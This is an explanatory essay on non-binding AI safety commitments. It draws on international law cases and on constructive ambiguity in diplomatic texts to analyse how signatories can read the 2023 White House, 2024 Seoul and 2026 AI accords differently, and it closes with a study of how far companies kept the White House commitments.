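# Non-binding AI safety commitments and how their parties read them differently

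## What non-binding AI commitments are and who has made them

A non-binding AI safety commitment is a pledge about how to build, test or release AI systems. Its parties do not intend it to be legally enforceable. Companies' pledges are usually called "voluntary commitments". Since 2023, AI developers and governments have signed a series of non-binding commitments, some at international summits and some at the White House.

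A promise that outside experts will test an AI model before its release can be made in a treaty, a contract or a public pledge. In a treaty, two states could each agree to require such tests of their own developers. If one fails to do so, the other can demand that it comply and repair the harm, can suspend its own obligations if the breach is serious, and can go to an international court if both have accepted that court's jurisdiction. In a contract, a developer could make the promise to a customer, who could sue for damages in an ordinary court if the developer broke it. If a developer instead signs a public pledge and then releases a model without the tests, journalists and legislators may criticize it and a regulator may ask whether it misled consumers, but ordinarily nobody can sue for breach of the pledge itself.

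The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge that six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord calls on companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator but is not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding".

### How a text shows what its parties intended

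Whether an agreement between states is legally binding depends on whether they intended it to be. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". It can consist of one document or several and have any title, so a "memorandum" or a "joint communiqué" can be a treaty. The parties' intention matters because two governments can put a promise in writing and still choose not to have it "governed by international law". The definition covers only agreements between states, so a company's promise to a government is not a treaty under the Convention.

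Governments often state in a non-binding text that it is not legally binding. When they don't, lawyers look in the drafting for signs of what the governments intended. Treaties tend to use "shall", "agree" and "undertake", while non-binding texts tend to use "will", "should", "intend to" or "aim to", and call their signatories "participants" rather than "parties". A treaty usually ends with clauses on ratification (a state's formal confirmation that it accepts the text), entry into force and withdrawal, and governments then register it with the United Nations. Ministers sign both kinds of text, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a text is binding.

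Verbs also carry different political weight in a non-binding text. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, governments "express our desire to pursue an approach to AI" that favours innovation, which is a very soft commitment. The White House statement on a follow-up meeting about the Accord is firmer in places. As CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted it, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, but they "committed to" having minimum standards for internal controls in place by the same date. Neither verb creates a legal duty, but "will aim to" also lets a company that misses the board meeting deadline say that it aimed to meet it.

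The text surrounding a commitment sometimes shows that it was not intended to be binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, which suggests that the steps were not already law.

### Two cases in which the line was hard to find

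Signs of this kind can mislead those who rely on them, as Bahrain found in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The two states had long disputed certain islands and the sea boundary between them, and Saudi Arabia had mediated since 1976. In December 1987 their rulers accepted, in letters to the Saudi king, that all the disputed matters should go to the court. A committee then failed to agree on how to describe those matters. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of the three states signed a document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed the two sides' earlier agreements, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and provided that the parties could then submit the matter to the court. No solution came, and on 8 July 1991 Qatar applied to the court alone.

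Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister declared that he had been willing to subscribe to a political understanding, but had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He said he could not have signed a treaty about territory that took effect at once, because Bahrain's constitution required a law to be passed first. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited until June 1991 to apply to register the minutes with the United Nations, and had never filed them with the Arab League.

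The court rejected all of this by 15 votes to 1. It held that the minutes listed commitments to which both governments had consented, so they were more than a summary of a discussion. It found no need to ask what either minister had privately intended. Because Bahrain's minister had signed such a text, he could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding. An unregistered treaty still binds its parties, although they may not invoke it before United Nations bodies.

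The court is best read as still applying the rule that intention decides, but looking for that intention in the words and the circumstances, and giving little weight to what one signatory later says he intended. A government that wants only a political understanding should therefore say so in the text.

The court's finding that the minutes were binding also did not settle what they meant. An earlier draft had allowed "either of the two parties" to go to the court. Bahrain had insisted on changing this to "the two parties", and argued that the change ruled out an application by Qatar alone. In 1994 the court did not decide that point and gave both states until 30 November to submit the whole dispute.

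France bound itself through its officials' statements, without any agreement. In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) dealt with Australia's attempt to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. France did not appear in court, but its officials repeatedly discussed the tests in public in the summer and autumn of 1974. In a communiqué of 8 June, the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move underground once that summer's series was complete. France went a little further in a diplomatic note to New Zealand, stating that the coming tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president told a press conference, without that proviso, that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in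 1975, and when someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's latest statement fell far short of a commitment and gave Australia no legal protection. The court disagreed, holding that a state that makes a public declaration and intends it to be binding must keep to it, even if no other state has accepted the declaration or given anything in return. The court based this on good faith, since other states may rely on what a government tells the world. It then held that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because France had already bound itself to do what Australia wanted.

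Not every ministerial speech about AI creates a duty. The court said that statements limiting a state's own freedom should be interpreted restrictively. The French statements were unusually specific, came from the head of state among others, and concerned conduct that was already the subject of a lawsuit. A summit declaration that AI should be safe has none of these features. The rule covers declarations by states, so it does not apply to a developer's announcement.

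### The International Law Commission's attempt to clarify the line

The United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, is now working on this distinction. The topic entered the Commission's active programme on 4 August 2023, according to AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), written by the member in charge of the topic, proposed six draft conclusions. The full Commission could not consider them that year, which it attributed to a shortened session (International Law Commission, 2025). ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, traced the problem to the United Nations' funding crisis. Forteau's third report followed on 3 February 2026, according to *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally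 Binding International Agreements* (Oyarzábal, 2026), and the Commission discussed both reports that spring.

On 5 June 2026 Fife, the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions and recommended that the Commission provisionally adopt them (*Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, 2026). They define a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, international organisations or both that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. Some members pointed out that a non-binding text may help to interpret a treaty, and it may have binding force under a participant's domestic law.

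Whether a text is legally binding depends on the participants' common intention, which must be established case by case. If the text does not address the question, the various elements are weighed together, and no single element suffices. If it includes a statement that it is not legally binding, the drafters call that statement "normally sufficient" to show the intention. They chose "normally" after some argued that such a clause should create a presumption, while others feared that this would let states freely disclaim a text whose other provisions were plainly those of a treaty. Fife gave the example of an agreement that contains both a clause declaring it non-binding and a clause on settling disputes.

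The committee will consider at its next session the list of indicators for texts that do not specify whether they are binding, arguably the part a foreign ministry would use most. So far it has left to its commentary cases where participants disagree about whether a document is binding, as roughly happened between Bahrain and Qatar. It also accepted that a common intention may sometimes be impossible to establish. Because the committee excluded private entities from the topic, its conclusions would apply to a summit declaration between states but not to a company's pledge.

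### Why parties choose a form that nobody can enforce

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the classic explanation of why states avoid treaties in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). He found four reasons: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to renegotiate as circumstances change, or to reach an agreement quickly. One of his examples is the end of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States privately told the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. Washington could not accept the delay and publicity that a treaty would have involved.

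Most of this also applies to AI. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the United States Senate, whereas a president can endorse a non-binding accord in an afternoon. A pledge is also easier to leave, because a signatory can simply stop following it. A state that wants to quit a treaty must usually follow its withdrawal clause, and if there is none, the state may have no right to leave. Uncertainty about the technology strengthens the case for flexibility, because a rule about which tests to run may be out of date before enough parliaments have approved it. Lipson wrote about states, but companies have a further motive, because a voluntary promise may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

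Non-binding commitments are less credible than binding ones. Lipson argued that states use treaties to stake their reputation on keeping a promise, and that informal agreements give other parties less to rely on because they are easier to abandon. A developer that accepts a costly delay to keep a pledge cannot be sure that its competitors will do the same, which is a serious weakness when the pledge concerns how quickly rivals release their products.

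### The main AI texts

Most of the AI texts concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The developers' promises often refer to a safety framework, a policy in which a developer publicly states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Such a policy depends on thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a commitment calls for action. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon unless the model has stronger protection against misuse.

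| Date | Text | Parties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies; eight more joined in September 2023 | Testing before release, security and sharing of information about risks |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Recognition of risks from frontier AI and a promise to cooperate on them |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first | Published safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks |
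| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation on safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 states and organisations, without the United States and the United Kingdom | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | States and international organisations | Wider access to AI and its benefits |
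| September 2026 | US-China arrangement | The United States and China | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, which each government described in its own readout (its published account of what was agreed) |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president | Internal controls, checks on those controls, outside audits and board oversight |

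The table leaves out the United States government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which the public had not seen by early September 2026. The government drew it up that summer in support of an executive order of 2 June. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework. Lipson's point about visible pledges applies here, because outsiders who cannot read a commitment cannot tell whether anyone has broken it.

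## How a text lets parties agree while they still disagree

Two signatories of the same AI commitment can read different duties into the same line. Sometimes this is an accident of drafting, but negotiators also deliberately choose wording that parties with opposed positions can each accept under their own reading. Diplomats call such wording constructive ambiguity, a term most writers credit to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, according to *Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers, 2021).

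### Constructive ambiguity and the notions next to it

Suppose a government wants the power to stop the release of an AI model that fails a safety test, and a developer wants to keep that decision for itself. They could write that the developer "will take full account of test results before release". The government can read this as a promise to hold back a model that fails, while the developer can read it as a promise to study the results and then decide. If each knows the other reads the line differently and both sign anyway, the wording is constructively ambiguous.

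A word is vague when its boundaries are blurred. If the developer promises not to release a model that poses "a severe risk", some models clearly pose one and others clearly don't, but nobody could say which side the models in between fall on. Even two people who agreed on everything about AI would run into these borderline cases. Negotiators can also use a vague word to hide a disagreement, for instance if they choose "severe" because one side has ten deaths in mind and the other ten thousand. The text is the same either way, so an outsider needs evidence of what the negotiators knew to tell whether the word hides a disagreement.

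The government and the developer could instead defer the question by writing, "We have not agreed who decides on release and will return to the question next year." No reader will think the question is settled, so neither side can present the text at home as a victory. They might add a without-prejudice clause, under which neither the agreement nor anything done under it strengthens or weakens either side's position. The developer could then delay one release at the government's request without the delay later counting as a concession that the government had a right to insist. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty protects territorial claims, and objections to them, in this way.

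In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a fourth arrangement, which is easy to confuse with constructive ambiguity. He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing on fundamental principle. For example, the government and the developer might agree that outside experts will test every model for four weeks before release, the government because it fears a catrastrophe and the developer because it wants to reassure customers. They agree on what to do, though not on why, whereas parties to a constructively ambiguous text agree only on its wording. When Sunstein's parties get stuck, they turn from an abstraction to something more particular, while negotiators looking for ambiguity usually turn to something more general.

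The contrast is less sharp in Sunstein's later work. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also counts agreements on abstract phrases, such as "equality under the law", as incompletely theorized. People who accept the same phrase can disagree about what it requires, much as the signatories of an ambiguous text do, even if nobody planned it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who worry about far more capable future systems to support some of the same policies while still disagreeing about which problem matters more. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. It probably works better among researchers, who may want the same audit despite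 having different fears, than between a company and a regulator, who often disagree about the audit itself.

### Resolution 242 and the missing "the"

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured East Jerusalem, the West Bank, the Gaza Strip, the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242* (1967), which sets out two principles for making peace. One is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The other is an end to the state of war and the right of every state to live "within secure and recognized boundaries". The preamble also emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

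The French text calls for withdrawal "des territoires occupés". "Des" combines "de" (from) and "les" (the), so a French reader would naturally understand "from the occupied territories", meaning all of them. The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". English and French were the Council's two working languages at the time, so nobody could simply dismiss the French text as a translation.

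According to McHugo's *Resolution 242* (2002), the Palestinians read the resolution as requiring Israel to withdraw from all the territory it occupied in 1967. On this reading, a final settlement may still move the border, but only by free agreement, and Israel would be as likely to give up land it held before 1967 as to gain any. On the opposing reading, Israel must withdraw from only some of the territories, which McHugo thinks implies a right to choose what to keep. He calls this the right-wing interpretation, although he thinks it is official Israeli policy.

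Meir Rosenne (2012) argues in *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242* that the resolution is the basis of Israel's legal right to "defensible borders", although the word "defensible" does not appear in it. An essay from the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2011) takes the resolution's "recognized" boundaries to mean agreed ones, and concludes that the parties must negotiate them in good faith.

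Both sides also claim that the resolution is clear. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the United Nations, argued that it is unambiguous because the Soviet Union tried to insert "all" before "territories" and failed. McHugo relies on the preamble. International law no longer lets a state acquire territory by war, even in self-defence, and he treats that prohibition as the foundation of the whole resolution. Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, likewise thinks that international law resolves the ambiguity about withdrawal. The missing "the" before "territories" proves little by itself, because a ban on smoking "in classrooms" applies to every classroom. The failed Soviet amendment is better evidence for Gold's side, though it is equally consistent with a decision to leave the question open.

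There is good evidence of such a decision. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, told the Council that negotiators had "deliberately and not accidentally excluded" crucial details to avoid prejudicing any party's negotiating position. Dean Rusk, then US secretary of state, later recalled that Washington had wanted the extent of the withdrawal left a little vague and open to negotiation. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, cites the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who reported that some delegations would accept only the French text and others only the English. De Lacharrière concluded that the Council could not have adopted the resolution without the ambiguity, and that Israel had pressed for the ambiguity to limit its defeat. Byers also notes that another jurist, Shabtai Rosenne, thought any ambiguity was unintentional. Eban's speech makes that hard to believe of the English wording,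 but whether the mismatch with the French was intended may be more open to argument.

Meir Rosenne points out that every major Arab-Israeli agreement from the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty of 1979 to the Oslo agreements of 1993 refers to the text. But the parties have never agreed on what its withdrawal clause means.

### The drafting devices

The AI texts contain few puzzles as neat as a missing article. Their drafters have more often relied on the devices below.

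| Device | Phrase | AI text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined key term | "severe risks" | Seoul commitments, 2024 | How much harm, and how likely, makes a risk severe |
| Softening verb | "work toward" information sharing | White House commitments, 2023 | Whether a company that has shared nothing has broken its promise |
| Standard set by the party itself | "deemed intolerable" | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Where the limit lies, since each company sets its own thresholds |
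| Relative scope | "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | White House commitments, 2023 | Which models the promise covers as the frontier moves |
| Task left to a later meeting | "meeting again in 2024" | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | What the states will do about the risks they have recognised |
| Separate texts for each side | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American account, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one | US-China arrangement, 2026 | What the two governments agreed to discuss |
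| Silence | "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws | White House commitments, 2023 | What a company must do if the tests reveal a danger |

These phrases do not prove that anyone meant to hide a disagreement. "Work toward" may reflect doubt about how companies could share information safely. A drafter can also combine devices, as in the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide both which risks are "severe" and when they become "intolerable". Two companies can therefore make the same promise and stop at very different points.

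Diplomats used most of these devices long before AI. China and the United States also put separate national positions into their texts on Taiwan. Byers gives the 1979 convention against hostage-taking as an example of silence. It neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory. Developed states wanted the widest scope to act when someone took their nationals hostage, while developing states feared that foreign troops would use rescue as a pretext to intervene. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted two openly contradictory resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice indispensable to peace in the area, and the other ruled out a durable peace for as long as the armistice continued.

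### Why the readings can stay apart

The UN Security Council negotiated Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons for eight weeks and adopted it unanimously on 8 November 2002. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". In March 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq and claimed the Council had authorised the invasion. France and Russia denied that it had.

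Britain's attorney general argued that Iraq's breach had revived the authority to use force that the Council had given in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He added that the Council had agreed only to "consider" any further failure by Iraq, and could have written "decide" if it had wanted a second vote. But the Council had left out "all necessary means", its traditional phrase for authorising force, and all its members, including the United States and Britain, had publicly confirmed that the resolution contained no "automaticity".

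Byers finds both arguments at least plausible and thinks the Council's members almost certainly saw this when they voted. Press reports he cites support this view. In February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington reportedly urged the Americans to drop their attempt at a second resolution. He warned that the legality of a war would be unclear if they went ahead without seeking one, but that the war would clearly be illegal if they sought one and failed.

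Each government probably also believed that its own reading was correct. Byers traces this to different methods of interpretation. The United States has tended to give more weight to a document's purpose and less to its exact words, while many other states start from the words. A reader who looks to purpose can presume that a Council that sets strict conditions wants someone to enforce them, while a reader who starts from the words will conclude that the Council has authorised force only if it clearly wrote so. The Vienna Convention has rules for weighing text and purpose in treaties, but Council resolutions are not treaties. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that readers should consider a resolution's language, the discussions behind it and the circumstances, but did not rank them.

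A court with jurisdiction would have had to choose between the two readings, because courts cannot normally leave a dispute undecided. The International Court of Justice made such a choice in 1995, when it accepted Qatar's application in its dispute with Bahrain over the words "the two parties". No court had jurisdiction over the dispute about Iraq, so each government applied its own method to the text and neither had to accept the other's answer. Byers quotes the British lawyer Arthur Watts, who suggested that states may need only a legal justification that is "not demonstrably rubbish", after which the matter becomes political.

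Further argument about the words may not help, since the parties disagree about more than words. In *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, Pehar treats such a conflict of interpretations as a conflict of beliefs. He says the parties can be sure of eliminating the ambiguity only by building shared beliefs. Likewise, an argument from grammar will not convince someone who doubts that an AI model could help cause a pandemic to accept a strict reading of "severe risks", and the companies that signed in Seoul gave nobody the authority to choose a reading for them.

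### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Cooperation on safety testing is worth 10 each to the government and the developer. There is a 50% chance that a test will one day reveal a danger, which raises the question of who decides on release. The party that doesn't get to decide loses 30. This is the developer's loss from shelving a finished model, or the government's loss from accepting a release it considers dangerous.

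Suppose that a clear text gives the decision to the government. The government expects to gain 10. The developer expects

10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5

and refuses to sign.

Now suppose that the text is ambiguous. If the question arises, the two sides will quarrel about what they agreed, which costs each of them 4, whoever wins. Each side believes that it has a 70% chance of prevailing, so it puts its expected loss from the decision at 0.3 × 30 = 9. Each therefore expects

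10 − 0.5 × (9 + 4) = 3.5

and both sign.

These beliefs cannot both be right. Only one side can prevail, so the true chances must add up to 100%, and theirs add up to 140%. If the question arises, one side will pay 30 and both will pay 4. The true value of the ambiguous text to the two of them together is

20 − 0.5 × (30 + 8) = 1

whereas the clear text would have been worth 10 − 5 = 5. The difference of 4 is the expected cost of the quarrel.

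The government could in principle persuade the developer to sign the clear text by offering a concession worth between 5 and 10, such as faster permits for data centres. But because both sides are overconfident, each expects 3.5 from the ambiguous text, or 7 between them, while the clear text is worth only 5 in total. However they divide that 5, at least one side will expect to do better under the ambiguous text.

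The outcome also depends on the probability p that the question arises. Each side expects 10 − 13p, so both will sign as long as p is below 10/13, or about 77%. But the true joint value is 20 − 38p, which falls to zero at about 53%. Between 53% and 77%, both sides will sign an agreement that can be expected to leave them worse off together than no agreement. If each side instead put its chances at 50%, both would still sign in the original example, with an expected gain of 0.5 each, but they would stop signing once p reached about 53%.

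### Whether ambiguity is worth its price

The example leaves out anything that might make the dispute less damaging or less likely over time. Defenders of ambiguity argue from such changes, as well as from the benefit of cooperating right away.

Ambiguous wording can bring parties immediate gains. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that negotiators deliberately included several kinds of ambiguity in the water-sharing annex to the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. Power was unequal, sovereignty was at stake and future conditions were uncertain. Some of the ambiguities let each government present the treaty differently at home and so defuse opposition. By accepting ambiguous wording on Iraq, France and Russia got weapons inspectors back into the country and postponed the war. Byers thinks that they also protected the existing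 law on the use of force. The United States might have weakened that law if it had justified its invasion purely as self-defence against a threat that was still developing, and an arguable authorisation from the Security Council reduced that danger. Cornish (2015), in *Governing Cyberspace through Constructive Ambiguity*, looks to the same method for cyberspace, where states disagree fundamentally about sovereignty.

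However, comparing an ambiguous text only with no text at all is too generous, because the parties might also have deferred the question openly or agreed on a narrower practice, as Sunstein's disputants do. If two governments calm their critics by describing the same treaty differently, at least one set of critics may have been misled. The stronger side may also gain more from the confusion. Pehar points to strong evidence that ambiguity was an instrument of power in the Rambouillet and Paris talks, which helped lead to NATO's air strikes on Yugoslavia in 1999. And Resolution 1441 postponed the war in Iraq by only about four months.

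A second argument is that positions may soften once the parties work together. Byers quotes the lawyer Richard Bilder, who thought that even an equivocal agreement can promote attitudes and set up institutions that make a genuine agreement easier later. If the parties wait, their positions may harden until they cannot agree even on equivocal words. Byers describes intentional ambiguity as a safety valve that buys time.

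Time can also make the disagreement worse. While Resolution 242 remained the agreed basis for peace, Israel settled many of its citizens in the occupied territories, which made a full withdrawal much harder. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) studied how the Israeli-Jordanian water agreement was implemented. When politics and the water supply were unstable, the parties saw clarifying an ambiguous clause as about much more than their dealings over water, and settling it became dramatically harder. Fischhendler concludes that this difficulty does not grow linearly, and that a disagreement that passes a certain threshold can escalate into conflict very quickly. He also finds early signs of the change, so parties who watch for them may be able to act before that point. Frontier AI looks more like the unstable case, because each more capable model makes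 it more likely that someone will have to decide what counts as a severe risk.

The parties may also hope to settle an ambiguous text's meaning through practice. Some ambiguities in the Israeli-Jordanian agreement gave the parties leeway to adjust the division of water in a crisis without renegotiating the treaty. They could work out these adjustments in a Joint Water Committee. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, the committee has three members from each government, oversees the agreement and deals with new problems.

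But practice settles a text's meaning only when the parties accept the same practice. The Vienna Convention gives weight to later conduct if it "establishes the agreement of the parties" on interpretation. One party's conduct alone shows only how that party reads the text. Byers warns that the more ambiguous a rule is, the more room power has to affect its application.

Byers also argues that an ambiguous text can favour one side in later negotiations. His example is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which lets members refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties "either by patents or by an effective sui generis system" (a special system of their own). He sees a deliberate contradiction, and expects the agreement's general aim of stronger protection to help those who want plant patents everywhere. But the two provisions can be reconciled,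 since a state may refuse plant patents and protect varieties through a special system. His wider point still seems right, because negotiators who return to a disputed question have to start from the existing text.

Byers observed that governments learned to be more careful about wording after the invasion of Iraq. The Security Council drafted its resolution of May 2003 so tightly that it left little room to claim the Council had retroactively approved the war.

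## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments: wording and record

Most leading AI companies have signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, or both. No court has interpreted either text, so the evidence of what they require comes from their wording, what companies have published since, and a public dispute over one Google model.

### The eight White House commitments

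In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight promises listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| | What the companies promised | Limited to certain models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To have their own staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes |
| 2 | To work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments | No |
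| 3 | To protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model | Yes |
| 4 | To reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes |
| 5 | To develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images | Yes |
| 6 | To publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models | Yes |
| 7 | To give priority to research on societal risks such as bias | No |
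| 8 | To develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No |

The detail under a heading often changes the promise. In the heading of the second commitment, companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information, but in the paragraph beneath it they commit to establish or join a forum on safety standards. That forum "can facilitate" information sharing, so a company that joins one where nobody shares anything has arguably kept its word. The fifth commitment does not cover text, and it requires companies to mark only the output of systems they introduce after they have developed a marking method, with no date set for developing one. The third commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta did not break it by publishing the weights of its Llama models.

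The White House introduced the list of commitments by writing that companies have a duty to test their products before the public gets them. The first commitment is less exact, because companies promise to develop a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" but don't promise to finish the tests before release. The wording of the sixth commitment, which refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", seems to imply that they will.

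### Which models the promises cover

Where a commitment in the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives as examples models more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excludes systems only as capable as GPT-4. A blog post, *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* (2023), treated GPT-4 and equally capable models as covered. CNAS's reading fits the wording better, because the text describes the covered models as more powerful than GPT-4.

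Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to overtake GPT-4 soon, so they would have had to do little under the July wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore uses a different baseline, "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Both versions contain the word "current", which could refer to the day of signing or the day of each later release. The table below shows the difference using invented capability scores. When the company signs, the best released model in the industry scores 100 and the company's own best scores 60.

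| What the company releases | July text, frontier at signing | July text, frontier at release | September text, own best at signing | September text, own best at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 80, soon after signing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A 150, when the industry's best is 200 and its own best is 80 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A cheaper 120, when the industry's best is 200 and its own best is 150 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
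| A 220, when the industry's best is 200 and it keeps a 250 in-house | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

If the frontier in the July text moves as new models are released, a company in second place never has to test its models under the first commitment, however dangerous they become. The models named as examples suggest that the frontier was meant to stay at its 2023 level, in which case the commitment covers nearly every leading model released since. The September text names no models, so a moving frontier seems the more natural reading there.

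The last row reflects a change in wording that the drafters may not have noticed. The July text compares a new model with models that companies have "released", while the September text compares it with the best model a company has "produced". A company that holds back its strongest model could therefore release a slightly weaker one outside the September scope. Both versions apply only to models that are more powerful "overall", so neither covers a model that is mediocre in general but very good at designing viruses.

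The September text covered more models but weakened some duties. Companies now had to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Testing and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", and a company can choose which confidentiality agreements it signs. A new sentence said that companies have different responsibilities. Neither text settles whether the September wording also applies to the first seven signatories.

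The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included none of these limits. It said the companies had promised that their own staff and outside experts would test "their AI systems before their release".

### Until regulation arrives

The companies say they "intend" their promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and in September called them "an important bridge to government action". In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT expected binding rules to take time and thought the commitments would provide some accountability until then.

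The clause leaves open whose regulations count. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A company could argue that such a law replaces its promises on testing and reporting. A critic could answer that the White House didn't have one state's law in mind, or that the law covers too few of the eight subjects.

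It is also unclear whether the commitments lapse one by one or all together. One by one is the more sensible reading, because no regulation is ever likely to require companies to work on early cancer detection. If the commitments could only lapse together, they might never lapse.

President Biden's executive order on AI, which the White House was already preparing in September 2023, also did not settle whether the voluntary commitments had ended. His successor revoked the order, but nobody revoked the commitments. If a company had treated the order as the regulation that ended its commitments, it would be unclear whether they applied again after the order was revoked.

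### What the companies have shown in public

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check whether companies kept the White House commitments. The researchers scored 16 companies, the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

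The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

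Companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the paper's summary, the average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. In the detailed results, the average was 22.9%, and ten companies scored zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is among the eleven zeros in the summary but has all three security points in the detailed table. Those points change the overall average by less than one percentage point.

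A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which is much weaker than proof that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything about what they do. A company might guard its weights well without describing its precautions, partly because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that other companies published something about each security measure, so companies that published nothing could probably disclose more without harm.

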